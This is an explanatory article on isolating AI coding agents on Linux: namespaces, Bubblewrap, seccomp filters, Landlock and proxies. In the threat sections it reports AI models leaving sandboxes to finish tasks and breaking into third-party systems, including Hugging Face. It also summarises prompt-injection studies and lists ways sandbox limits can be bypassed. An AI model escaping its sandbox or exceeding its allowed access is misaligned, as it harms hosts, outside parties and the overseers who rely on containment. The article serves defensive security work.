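# Sandboxing AI Agents on Linux: How Isolation Works and What Auditing Can and Cannot Assure

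## What must a sandbox for an AI agent prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, file access and network requests. Agents run commands and programs that no person has read, so operators often put them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the programs inside it can read, change or contact. Five well-known Linux tools for building sandboxes are older than today's coding agents: Bubblewrap, a small launcher that gives a command a restricted view of the computer; Docker and Podman, which run software in containers; gVisor, which stands between a program and the operating system; and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines.

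Many people run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people and found that fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a Zurich startup community and a university course, so the figure is a rough estimate at best. Default settings may be one reason. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

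### From a request to a system call

Suppose a developer types "run the tests in this project". The model only produces text, and a program around it, the agent runtime, acts on that text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The runtime sends the model a list of messages, executes any tool call in the reply, appends the result to the list and sends it back. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit. Here the tool is a shell, and for a Python project the command is probably `pytest`, a popular test runner.

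The runtime starts a shell, and the shell starts pytest. Each is a process, meaning a running program with its own memory and ID number. A process cannot directly access the disk or the network card. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls hardware, memory, files and processes, and a process must make a system call to request anything from it. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". A test run makes many of these calls, including `fork` to create a process, `execve` to load a program into it, `openat` to open a file and `connect` to reach another computer.

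Much of the code making those calls comes from the project. Pytest runs the project's tests and, as its *Writing plugins* explains, also finds and loads files named `conftest.py` in the test directories. A developer who approves the command `pytest` has approved whatever the project's contributors put in those files, and can't tell from the command what that is.

All of this code runs with the developer's access. A new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, and Linux uses these IDs to decide who may open a file. If the developer's account can read a private SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines, the test code can read it too. The new process also gets a copy of its parent's environment, which *environ(7)* describes as a list of "name=value" strings, and developers often keep passwords and access tokens there.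 By default, an ordinary process may also try to connect to any network address the computer can reach.

The test code normally runs without the privileges of root, the administrator account with user ID 0. In the traditional Unix scheme, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, root's processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while other users' processes are subject to them. The tests therefore cannot replace the system's own files. This gives limited protection on a developer's machine, where the source code and the keys belong to the ordinary account anyway.

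A sandbox must remove some of this inherited access. Its trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents with about 7,000 lines of its own code, but its trusted computing base also includes the host's kernel and the agent runtime. The threat model excludes kernel flaws and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing.

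The attack surface is the set of interfaces through which a confined program can reach trusted code. For an unconfined Linux process, it includes several hundred system calls, each of them a way into the kernel. Blocking some of these calls shrinks the attack surface, so the program can reach fewer flaws in the trusted computing base, but the base stays the same size and the flaws remain.

### Three sources of harm

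Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the risks by whether they come from the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users can cause harm on purpose or through carelessness. A developer might tell the agent to run a test suite without noticing that the suite's settings point at a live database.

Models can also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, and SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic observes that better models misread situations less often but are also better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to forbid.

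An outsider can attack the agent's software by conventional means or use prompt injection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, define prompt injections as instructions that a third party inserts into the data or environment an agent processes, to manipulate its output or harm its user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the adversary and tries to bypass the model's safeguards. Injection is possible because the user's request and the contents of a third party's file reach the model as parts of the same text. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way.

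*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 15 of the 41 scenarios, the target was a coding agent in a software repository, and the attack text was planted in places such as comments and configuration files. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed a successful attack. The entrants had an easier task than real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

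Newer models resist those attacks much better. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that share notes and get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three open-weight models did so in one each. The researchers switched off the defences that Google places around its models and tried to provoke only harmless actions, so these results are not failure rates for products.

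Gemini 4 Argon survived the first 150 tries in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, but in 87% of scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon itself ran it. A model's measured resistance therefore depends a good deal on the attacker, which an operator cannot choose.

An attacker may not need to fool the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) considers an attacker who can change any file in a repository, through a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or a contributor's stolen account, and hopes users will clone it and run an agent on it before anyone notices. Planted text might persuade the agent to run a malicious script. But malicious code in `conftest.py` would run as soon as the agent ran the project's pytest tests at the developer's request. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not prevent this, because the model would have made no mistake.

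The categories also overlap in practice. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, an employee pasted hostile instructions from an email into the agent, so they reached the model as if they were the user's own.

This is the main argument for a boundary that works the same way whatever the cause. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of why it turned hostile. If the kernel blocks access to a file, it does so whether the request comes from a careless user's command, a misbehaving model or an attacker. For the same reason, enforcement belongs outside the agent. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so whatever subverts the agent could also subvert the enforcement.

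A sandbox restricts actions regardless of what causes them, so it cannot prevent harmful uses of the actions it permits. If the tests are allowed to write to the project directory, they can also wreck it. Training and filters that make the model less likely to misbehave therefore still matter for permitted actions.

### Four things to protect

"Secure" can mean several things here, and a sandbox may manage one of them and fail at another.

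A sandbox must protect the host, which is the computer it runs on. The tests must not be able to install malware on the host, or read or alter files that the operator never placed inside the sandbox. An escape occurs when a confined program gains access that its sandbox was meant to deny, and most people who use the term are thinking of access to the host.

Other tenants are the people whose work shares the same machine or cluster. A developer's laptop usually has none, while a cloud service may have thousands. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists shared hosts, graphics processors, storage systems and networks among the paths by which one tenant could steal another's data or move into another's environment.

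A sandbox must also stop programs from sending the data inside it elsewhere. The agent needs the source code to do its job, so the code has to be in the sandbox. Even if the host is fully protected, running the tests could upload the whole project to a stranger.

A sandbox must also protect outside systems from the agent. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent with a valid password can do damage at an outside service without escaping, so operators also limit the credentials they give it.

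### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. A compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys if it had open network access, and if its file access were unrestricted, it could escape the sandbox and so regain the network.

File limits often restrict writing much more than reading, so an agent under them may still be able to read SSH keys. With Claude Code's sandbox on, commands can by default write to the project directory and a temporary one, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Unless the operator also blocks those reads, only the network limits stop the agent from sending the keys elsewhere.

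If a sandbox limits network access but not where a program can write, the program can change a file that a later program will run or read as its settings, such as a shell's startup file. If that later program runs outside the sandbox, the change takes effect with the user's full access, and the sandbox's network limits no longer apply.

Even with both kinds of limit, a sandbox that allows some network access can leak data the agent can read, as Anthropic warns in its documentation. Most agents need some access because they call a model over the internet and fetch packages. Wang and Zheng point to the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. They argue that confining a single process cannot prevent this combination, because a legitimate step often needs all three. They propose splitting the job into stages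 with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access. For instance, installing a project's packages requires a connection, but running its tests afterwards often does not.

### Whose kernel, and why trust it?

Sandboxes differ most in which kernel handles the confined program's system calls. Bubblewrap, Docker and Podman ordinarily let the program call the host's kernel, under restrictions. If the program can reach a flaw in that kernel, it may escape the restrictions and gain access to everything else on the machine. gVisor and Firecracker supply a separate kernel. gVisor's is an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel, while Firecracker runs a complete Linux kernel inside a microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices.

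Prasakis argues that containers isolate less well than microVMs, because a hostile program in a microVM would have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the host program that sets up the machine and emulates its devices, to reach the host. An operator who chooses microVMs still has to trust the code that enforces isolation, but that code is different. Prasakis does not rank every sandbox that shares a kernel below microVMs, because the comparison depends on the threat model.

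The need for speed pushes some designers in the opposite direction, because an agent may start dozens of commands a minute. Wang and Zheng, who have a competing product, give start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker.

Whichever design the operator picks, some code remains that has to be right, and there are two broad grounds for believing that it is.

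Audited isolation is isolation that people trust because of review, testing, attack exercises, logs and experience in use. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares sandboxes on such evidence, including their known past flaws, how quickly they are patched, and fuzzing (feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks).

Verified isolation means that a machine-checked proof shows that a model of the implementation meets a stated property under stated assumptions. The proof covers every behaviour of the model, including those no tester thought to try, but not hardware or software that the model leaves out.

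## How do namespaces and Bubblewrap limit what a process can reach?

Bubblewrap has about 4,500 lines of C, according to Debian's *Bubblewrap*, a page that includes the project's README. The Linux kernel isolates the processes, and Bubblewrap mostly sets up namespaces and their contents. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of a resource, such as files or network interfaces. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. A process can have a new namespace of one type and share the rest with the machine's other processes.

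### What changes inside each namespace

Linux presents all files as a single tree that starts at `/`. A mount attaches a disk, a directory or a piece of memory somewhere in that tree, and a process in its own mount namespace has its own list of mounts. The new list starts as a copy of the old one, so a new namespace hides nothing until the launcher changes the list. The launcher might leave out the home directory, or add a bind mount, which makes an existing directory also appear elsewhere in the tree. A program that writes through a bind mount changes the original files, unless the mount is read-only.

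A PID (process ID) namespace has its own process numbers, starting at 1. Processes inside it cannot see or send signals to any process outside. Without this limit, test code could kill the developer's editor, because Linux lets a process stop others that belong to the same user. Processes on the host can still see and stop the sandboxed ones. Tools such as `ps` read their list of processes from `/proc`, a directory whose contents the kernel generates, so the launcher must also mount a new `/proc` to match the new namespace.

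A network namespace has its own network devices, addresses, routes and ports. A new one has only a loopback device, which carries a machine's traffic to itself, so no network traffic can leave. Inside the sandbox, `localhost` refers only to the sandbox. A test can start a web server there and connect to it, but cannot connect over the network to a database running outside the sandbox on the same laptop.

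Processes on the same machine commonly communicate through Unix domain sockets, which usually appear as files. A process can connect to a socket file in its own file tree even from another network namespace, so the mount list controls access to these sockets.

User namespaces isolate user IDs and privileges. A process can have an ordinary user ID outside the namespace and ID 0 (root) inside it. Linux divides root's power into separate privileges called capabilities, and the first process in a new user namespace starts with all of them. Kerrisk (2023) demonstrates this in *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces* with a small program. When an ordinary user with ID 1000 runs it, the new process has a full set of capabilities.

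These capabilities apply only to resources that the namespace governs. According to the Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)*, when the process tries to change the computer's hostname, the kernel checks for the privilege in the user namespace that owns the process's copy of the hostname. No namespace governs the calendar clock or the loading of kernel modules, so setting the clock or loading a module requires privileges in the original user namespace. For files, the kernel translates the process's user ID back to the original one before it checks permissions. A process that is root inside the namespace therefore has the same access as the developer to any of the developer's files in its directory tree.

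Creating most types of namespace requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad administrative capability. The exception is user namespaces, which any process has been able to create since Linux 3.8. If a process requests a user namespace and other types in one call, the kernel creates the user namespace first, which gives the process the privilege to create the others. An ordinary user can therefore build a sandbox without root privileges.

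The other four types matter less here. An IPC namespace isolates some kinds of shared memory and message queues. A UTS namespace has its own hostname. A time namespace can have its own values for the clocks that count from start-up, but not for the date. A cgroup namespace changes which part of the control group hierarchy a process sees.

Control groups, which are separate from namespaces, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a set of processes may use, but hide nothing from them. Namespaces don't limit resource use, so a test that keeps allocating memory can freeze the laptop even from inside a sandbox that hides every private file. Bubblewrap has no option to set control group limits, and its maintainers concede that the tool may make it easier for a logged-in user to overload the machine. An operator can add limits by starting Bubblewrap through another tool, such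 as `systemd-run`.

### How Bubblewrap starts a command

The program's name on the command line is `bwrap`, and its manual page, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, describes what it does with its options.

It begins by creating namespaces. It always creates a mount namespace, and options request the others. `--unshare-all` requests every type except time.

Bubblewrap then builds a new file tree, starting from an empty filesystem that exists only in memory and vanishes when the last process exits. It applies the file options in the order the caller gives them. `--ro-bind` mounts a host path read-only, `--bind` mounts one writable, and other options create temporary directories or a new `/proc`. Because the tree starts empty, any path the caller forgets is missing from the sandbox. This usually makes a command fail, which is much safer than leaking a file.

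Bubblewrap then makes the new tree the root directory and drops its privileges. By default the sandboxed process keeps no Linux capabilities, even inside its own user namespace. Bubblewrap also sets a kernel flag called "no new privileges", which disables setuid programs such as `sudo`. These programs normally run with the rights of the file's owner, often root, regardless of who starts them.

Finally, Bubblewrap starts the command. With a PID namespace, process 1 is a small helper that cleans up after finished processes, and the command is process 2. If Bubblewrap cannot create the namespaces, switch to the new filesystem tree, or drop its capabilities, it exits with an error without running the command.

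### A command line for a coding agent

Suppose a developer with the account name `ana` wants an agent to run the tests in `/home/ana/project`. Python and pytest are installed under `/usr`. The agent runtime stays outside the sandbox, because it has to contact the model, and it starts each shell command like this:

```
bwrap \
    --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
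    --symlink usr/bin /bin \
    --symlink usr/lib /lib \
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --proc /proc \
    --dev /dev \
    --tmpfs /tmp \
    --bind /home/ana/project /work \
    --chdir /work \
    --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
    --new-session --die-with-parent \
    python3 -m pytest
```

The system's programs and libraries are under `/usr`, which the tests can read but not change. The three symbolic links make these files available at their usual paths. `/proc`, `/dev` and `/tmp` are new, so the tests don't get the host's versions. The project appears as `/work`, and the tests can write to it. No option adds `/home`, so it doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

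`--clearenv` removes the environment variables the command would otherwise inherit. `--new-session` disconnects the command from the developer's terminal. Without this option or a suitable system-call filter, a sandboxed program may be able to run commands outside the sandbox. `--die-with-parent` kills everything in the sandbox when `bwrap` or the program that started it ends, so no stray server keeps running.

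`--unshare-user` is needed as well as `--unshare-all`, which tries to create a user namespace but carries on if it can't. `--unshare-user` makes the namespace compulsory, and `--disable-userns`, which stops the sandboxed command from creating further user namespaces, requires `--unshare-user`.

**Editing a project file.** The test code tries to open `/work/app.py` for writing. The kernel follows the path through the sandbox's mount list to `/home/ana/project/app.py`, then checks that the mount is writable and that the file's permissions allow the write. Both checks succeed, the second because Bubblewrap has kept the developer's user ID, and any writes change the real file immediately. Opening a file under `/usr` for writing fails with the error "Read-only file system".

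Bubblewrap does not back up files that the tests overwrite. A developer who wants to discard or review changes can replace the writable mount with an overlay, which combines the original files with a separate layer for new writes. With `--tmp-overlay`, that layer is in memory and disappears when the sandbox exits, while `--overlay` keeps it in a directory the developer chooses.

The project folder can also contain files that later run outside the sandbox, such as Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at events like a commit. Mounting `.git/hooks` read-only would stop the tests from changing them, but this mount has to come after the writable mount of the project, which would otherwise cover it. Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to hooks, shell start-up files and several kinds of settings file by default. A mount needs something to attach to, so if any of these files are missing,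 the sandbox puts an empty, read-only placeholder at each missing path while a command runs.

The test code tries to open the developer's SSH key, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The kernel looks for `/home` in the sandbox's filesystem tree, finds nothing and returns "No such file or directory". It never checks the key's permissions, which would have allowed the read because the process still has the developer's user ID. If someone added `--ro-bind /home /home` to get a tool working, the test code could read the key.

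Many developers also run `ssh-agent`, which holds keys in memory and uses them on behalf of other programs. A program that can connect to the `ssh-agent` Unix socket can log in to other machines without reading the key. Here the socket is on a path that the sandbox doesn't include.

The test code tries to connect to a server by its IP address. The only device in its network namespace is loopback and there is no route to anywhere else, so the kernel returns "Network is unreachable". If the code uses a hostname, it fails earlier, because it can't reach a name server to look up the address.

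### Letting some traffic through

Some steps, such as installing packages, need the internet. Bubblewrap's `--share-net` option gives the command access to the host's whole network. Network namespaces cannot filter traffic by website, so narrower access requires extra software.

Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, on which Claude Code's sandbox is built, keeps the separate network namespace and adds proxies, which are programs that make connections for other programs. The proxies run on the host, outside the sandbox. The sandbox reaches them through a Unix domain socket, the channel that network namespaces leave open.

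Suppose `npm`, a package installer, tries to contact its registry. The runtime has set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which direct programs to a proxy at a local address. `npm` connects to that address inside the sandbox, where a relay called `socat` passes the traffic through the Unix socket to the proxy. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If it is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up the address and opens the connection from the host. If it is on neither list, Claude Code may ask the user, depending on its settings.

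A program that ignores the environment variables gets no connection. Anthropic gives plain `ssh` and most database drivers as examples, and says that non-TCP traffic, such as `ping`, cannot leave either. This is inconvenient, but it means that a hostile program can't get around the limit by bypassing the proxy, because the namespace has no other way out.

The proxy has the host's network access, so a sandboxed process could use it to reach services that the namespace hides. By default, the proxy therefore refuses connections to an allowed hostname that resolves only to local addresses, except for `localhost` names. Local addresses include the one from which machines in a cloud service fetch their settings and often their credentials.

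The proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in requests to approved hosts. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, and decryption is an experimental option.

By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname the client supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the list. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can also give the code somewhere to send stolen data. The proxy and its settings are part of the trusted computing base, and they can contain bugs. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, versions of the runtime before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy allowed no domains.

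### What the boundary depends on

These protections depend on the host's kernel, and a serious kernel flaw can let a program escape the sandbox even if the mount list is perfect. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes such a flaw in the kernel's futex code, which programs use to coordinate access to shared data. The flaw let an ordinary local user become root and also made container escapes possible. No namespace blocks a program's access to that code. Bubblewrap can load a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs at each system call to allow or refuse it, but the caller has to write the filter, and blocking futexes would break many programs.

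Bubblewrap's maintainers write that the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap", which the caller chooses. Some callers use it only to rearrange files, not for security. The manual gives the games platform Steam as an example. A recent option, `--not-a-security-boundary`, lets such callers continue after certain set-up failures.

Sockets need more care than ordinary files because they connect to programs that usually run outside the sandbox. The README warns that a sandboxed program with access to a D-Bus socket, which desktop programs use to send each other requests, can get the system's service manager to run commands for it. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the host. Mounting a socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because connecting to a socket doesn't count as writing to the filesystem.

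This matters for Claude Code's default policy, which lets commands read nearly the whole computer. The file tree they can read includes the host's sockets, and blocking those depends on an optional seccomp filter. The short mount list in the example above leaves the sockets out.

Open files are another exception, because a process normally inherits the files and connections its parent has open and can use them without looking up a path. If the agent runtime starts `bwrap` with a private file still open, the sandboxed command may be able to read that file even though it appears nowhere in the command's file tree.

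### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Before ordinary users could create user namespaces, tools like Bubblewrap needed root privileges to set up a sandbox, so administrators installed `bwrap` as a setuid program. A bug in it could then give any local user root. Debian (2026) patched a flaw of this kind in April, though most Debian systems were safe because they no longer installed `bwrap` as setuid. According to NewReleases' *github containers/bubblewrap v0.12.0*, the project has since removed setuid support, partly because nearly all modern distributions allow unprivileged user namespaces to some extent.

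That release also fixed a bug in the setup code that could create files outside the sandbox. A launcher without root privileges can still have such bugs, but they expose only what the user could already change, so user namespaces are clearly safer for Bubblewrap itself.

Unprivileged user namespaces expose more of the kernel to attack. A process with full capabilities in its own namespace can call kernel code that once served only root, such as the code for mounting filesystems. Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, points out that this would be a problem even if user namespaces had no bugs, because ordinary users could now reach a bug in any of the privileged code behind them. Loutfi cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits Google saw needed unprivileged user namespaces. That figure is not a share of all kernel flaws, but it is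 large enough to explain why distributions object to leaving the feature open to every program.

Debian, Ubuntu and others have long had a switch that turns the feature off for the whole system. Using it breaks desktop environments, container tools and other software, so it serves only as an emergency measure. Ubuntu introduced a more selective restriction in version 23.10 and planned to enable it by default in 24.04. The restriction uses AppArmor, a part of the kernel that limits programs according to profiles. Programs with a suitable profile can use user namespaces as before. A program without one can still create a user namespace, according to Launchpad's *Comment 1 for bug 2063976*, but AppArmor denies it privileged operations inside. Ubuntu's developers chose this over blocking the namespace's creation because many programs handle the later error better.

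Bubblewrap is an awkward case because it exists to run any program in a new user namespace. If `bwrap` had an unrestricted profile, any other program could bypass the restriction by calling it. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* gives this as the reason for planning no profile for it in Ubuntu 24.04. On affected machines, Claude Code's sandbox cannot start until the user adds a profile or lifts the restriction. Until then, unless the user has made the sandbox compulsory, Claude Code runs commands without it, subject to its usual permission rules, so a restriction meant to protect the kernel can leave an agent with more access to the developer's files.

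Researchers at the security company Qualys found three ways to bypass the restriction under certain circumstances. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* says these bypasses are not vulnerabilities because a program that uses them gains only what most distributions allow anyway, and that imperfect protection is better than none. Ubuntu has since tightened a related setting. In *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a thread on a container software forum, one participant objects that the setting is off in all other distributions and breaks almost every container manager that relies on user namespaces.

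An operator who sandboxes an agent can avoid part of this trade-off. Bubblewrap needs a user namespace to build the sandbox, but the tests inside rarely need to create another. The `--disable-userns` option prevents them from doing so, which closes that route to the extra kernel code. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks new user namespaces by default. This breaks some tools, including rootless Podman and the Chromium browser, which uses namespaces for its own sandbox. Claude Code has a setting that allows new user namespaces again, but Anthropic warns that turning it on can let code from a sandboxed command run outside the sandbox.

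## How do seccomp and Landlock limit what a process can ask of the kernel?

A process in its own namespaces can still make almost any system call. Two other Linux features, seccomp and Landlock, restrict these requests, and an ordinary user can apply both. With a seccomp filter, the kernel checks each call before carrying it out. Landlock adds checks deeper in the kernel, where a process would gain access to a file, a network port or another process.

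### What a filter receives and returns

A seccomp filter is a short program written in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF). A process gives the filter to the kernel, which then runs it at every system call the process makes. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter's input is a read-only record containing the system call's number, a value identifying the processor architecture, the memory address of the instruction that made the call, and six 64-bit slots for the call's arguments.

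The filter can compare these numbers and calculate with them, but it has no other information. It cannot find out which files the process has open or what it did a moment ago. It ends by returning one of eight verdicts, listed here in order of precedence:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
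| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| Notify | Pauses the thread and passes the call to another process, the supervisor |
| Trace | Passes the call to an attached debugger, which can change or skip it |
| Log | Logs the call, then runs it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

If a filter returns a value the kernel doesn't recognise, the kernel kills the process. For an agent's commands, returning an error is often more useful than killing the process, because the program can report the error for the agent to read.

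A process can have several seccomp filters. The kernel runs all of them at each system call, newest first, and applies the result with the highest precedence. If a launcher's filter refuses a call and a later one allows it, the kernel refuses it. A sandboxed program can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove the ones it started with.

Child processes inherit the filters, and the filters stay in force when a process loads a new program with `execve`. If the launcher installs a filter and then starts a shell, the filter also covers pytest run from that shell and anything the tests start.

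An ordinary process must set the "no new privileges" flag, which Bubblewrap sets anyway, before it can install a filter. The flag prevents a malicious filter from interfering with a privileged program such as `sudo`. Root programs call `setuid` to give up their privileges, and the filter could skip that call while reporting success. The program might then continue as root when its code assumes otherwise. A process that holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its user namespace can install filters without the flag.

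### A filter that refuses Unix-domain sockets

A network namespace leaves Unix-domain socket files within reach, but a filter can stop a program from creating the socket it would need to connect to one. This one is for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors:

```
if architecture is not x86-64:
    kill the process
if call number >= 0x40000000:            # x32 calls
    kill the process
if call number == 41:                    # socket
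    family = lower 32 bits of argument 0
    if family == 1:                      # Unix-domain
        return error "Operation not permitted"
allow the call
```

If the test code tries to create a Unix-domain socket, the filter receives call number 41 with 1 as the first argument, and the kernel returns the error. For an ordinary internet socket, the first argument is 2, so the kernel creates the socket, but the network namespace still limits where its traffic can go.

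The first two checks are needed because the same processor accepts system calls under more than one numbering scheme. Call 41 is `socket` for 64-bit programs, but for 32-bit programs it is `dup`, which duplicates a reference to an open file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering on the call number without checking the architecture as the biggest pitfall. A third scheme, x32, has the same architecture value as ordinary 64-bit calls and differs only by one bit in the call number, so it needs a separate check.

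The filter reads only the lower 32 bits of the argument for a similar reason. `socket` ignores the upper 32 bits, but the filter's input includes them. If a filter blocked Unix-domain sockets by comparing all 64 bits with 1, a process could set an upper bit to avoid the match, and the kernel would still treat the call as a request for a Unix-domain socket.

This filter is still incomplete. `socketpair` also creates Unix-domain sockets, and io_uring, a newer interface through which programs queue work for the kernel, can create sockets without calling `socket`. Any list of forbidden calls needs updating whenever the kernel gains another way to do the same thing. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the permitted calls instead.

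It is hard to list in advance every call an agent will need, because it may run any compiler, package installer or test suite. If the list omits a call that a program needs only rarely, the failure may not show up in testing. A routine update can also change which calls a program makes. In version 2.26, the standard C library's function for opening files switched from `open` to `openat`, so a list that included only the older call would have broken most programs. Developers can use the log verdict to find out which calls a program makes, but only for the code they run.

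Claude Code's optional filter blocks Unix-domain sockets in much the same way, and its side effects show how coarse the method is. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project, describes signed Git commits that fail inside the sandbox because Git cannot reach the program that holds the signing key. Adding the socket's path to the lists of permitted files doesn't help, because the filter blocks the creation of the socket, which happens before any path is supplied. The guide's remedy is to run such commands outside the sandbox, which also removes all of the sandbox's other protections from them.

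Leaving the filter out also has a drawback on WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. A Linux process there can start a Windows program by sending a request over a Unix socket, and Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox can block that socket only if the user has installed the filter.

### Why a filter cannot check where a connection goes

It would be useful to let the tests connect to one package server and no other. The call to check is `connect`, which takes a number that identifies the socket, a pointer to the destination address, and the length of that address. A pointer is the location of some data in the process's memory. A filter might receive these three values:

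```
connect(3, 0x7ffd5c2a1040, 16)
```

The destination is in the 16 bytes stored at that location. The filter receives the location but cannot read the bytes, so it cannot distinguish the package server from an attacker's machine. File names and the arguments of a new program have the same problem, because `openat` and `execve` receive pointers to them.

The Linux kernel documentation presents this limit as a benefit, because reading the memory would allow a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Threads of one process share memory. Suppose one thread calls `connect` with the package server's address, and a checker reads the address and approves it. A second thread could then replace the address before the kernel reads it to make the connection, and the process would connect to an address the checker had not approved. The numbers in the filter's own input are safe from this race because another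 thread cannot change them after the call has begun.

### Passing the call to a supervisor

Since version 5.0, Linux has offered a partial way around the pointer problem, called user notification. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the sandboxed process installs a filter that returns the notify verdict for certain calls, and a supervisor outside the sandbox gets a channel to listen on. When the process makes one of those calls, the kernel pauses the thread that made it and sends the supervisor the call number and arguments. The supervisor is an ordinary program with access to the process's memory, so it can follow the pointer and read the address.

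The supervisor can then supply a result, such as an error or the outcome of an action it performed itself, and the kernel returns this to the sandboxed process as if the call had run. Since Linux 5.5, the supervisor can instead tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the arguments from the process's memory again, and another thread may have changed them since the supervisor looked. The manual page therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". It is meant to help a container do something it lacks the privileges for, such as mounting a disk, while the kernel still applies its ordinary checks to any call that continues.

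The race described in the warning affects only calls that the kernel continues, although the warning, taken literally, rules out any sandbox that relies on a supervisor to enforce its limits. A supervisor can avoid the race by copying the address once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself, so that later changes to the original memory have no effect. The Linux kernel documentation also advises copying all arguments before making any decision.

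The supervisor is hard to write correctly. After each read of the process's memory, it must confirm that the paused call is still waiting, because a signal can interrupt the call and the process may then reuse that memory. The supervisor also acts with its own access, which is wider than the sandbox's, so a mistake in its code could give the confined program some of that access. If the supervisor crashes, the calls it was meant to handle fail rather than go through unchecked.

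### What Landlock adds

Landlock avoids the race by checking later. It is part of the kernel, so when a process opens a file, the kernel reads the name, finds the file and then checks Landlock's rules against that file. Swapping the name after the kernel has read it doesn't change which file is checked or opened.

Landlock's developer, Salaün (2026), explains in *Landlock* how a process uses it to confine itself. The process first creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of access it will control, such as reading files or connecting to TCP ports. Landlock will deny everything on this list unless a rule allows it, so the process then adds rules that allow particular kinds of access to a directory and its contents, or to a port. Finally, it sets the "no new privileges" flag and asks the kernel to enforce the ruleset. The process can't undo this step, and any processes it creates later inherit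 the restrictions.

For ana's project, the Landlock rules might allow reading and executing files under `/usr`, and reading and writing files under `/home/ana/project` and a temporary directory. If the tests try to open ana's SSH key, the kernel returns "Permission denied". Landlock leaves the file tree unchanged and refuses access to parts of it, whereas Bubblewrap hides the key.

Landlock does not need a user namespace, so it avoids the dispute over whether ordinary users should be able to create one. A process can add more rulesets, up to 16 layers in all. It can open a file only if every layer and all the ordinary permission checks allow it.

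Landlock has grown a good deal since it first appeared in Linux 5.13. Programs can ask the kernel which version of the interface it supports, and each version controls more:

| Interface version | What it added |
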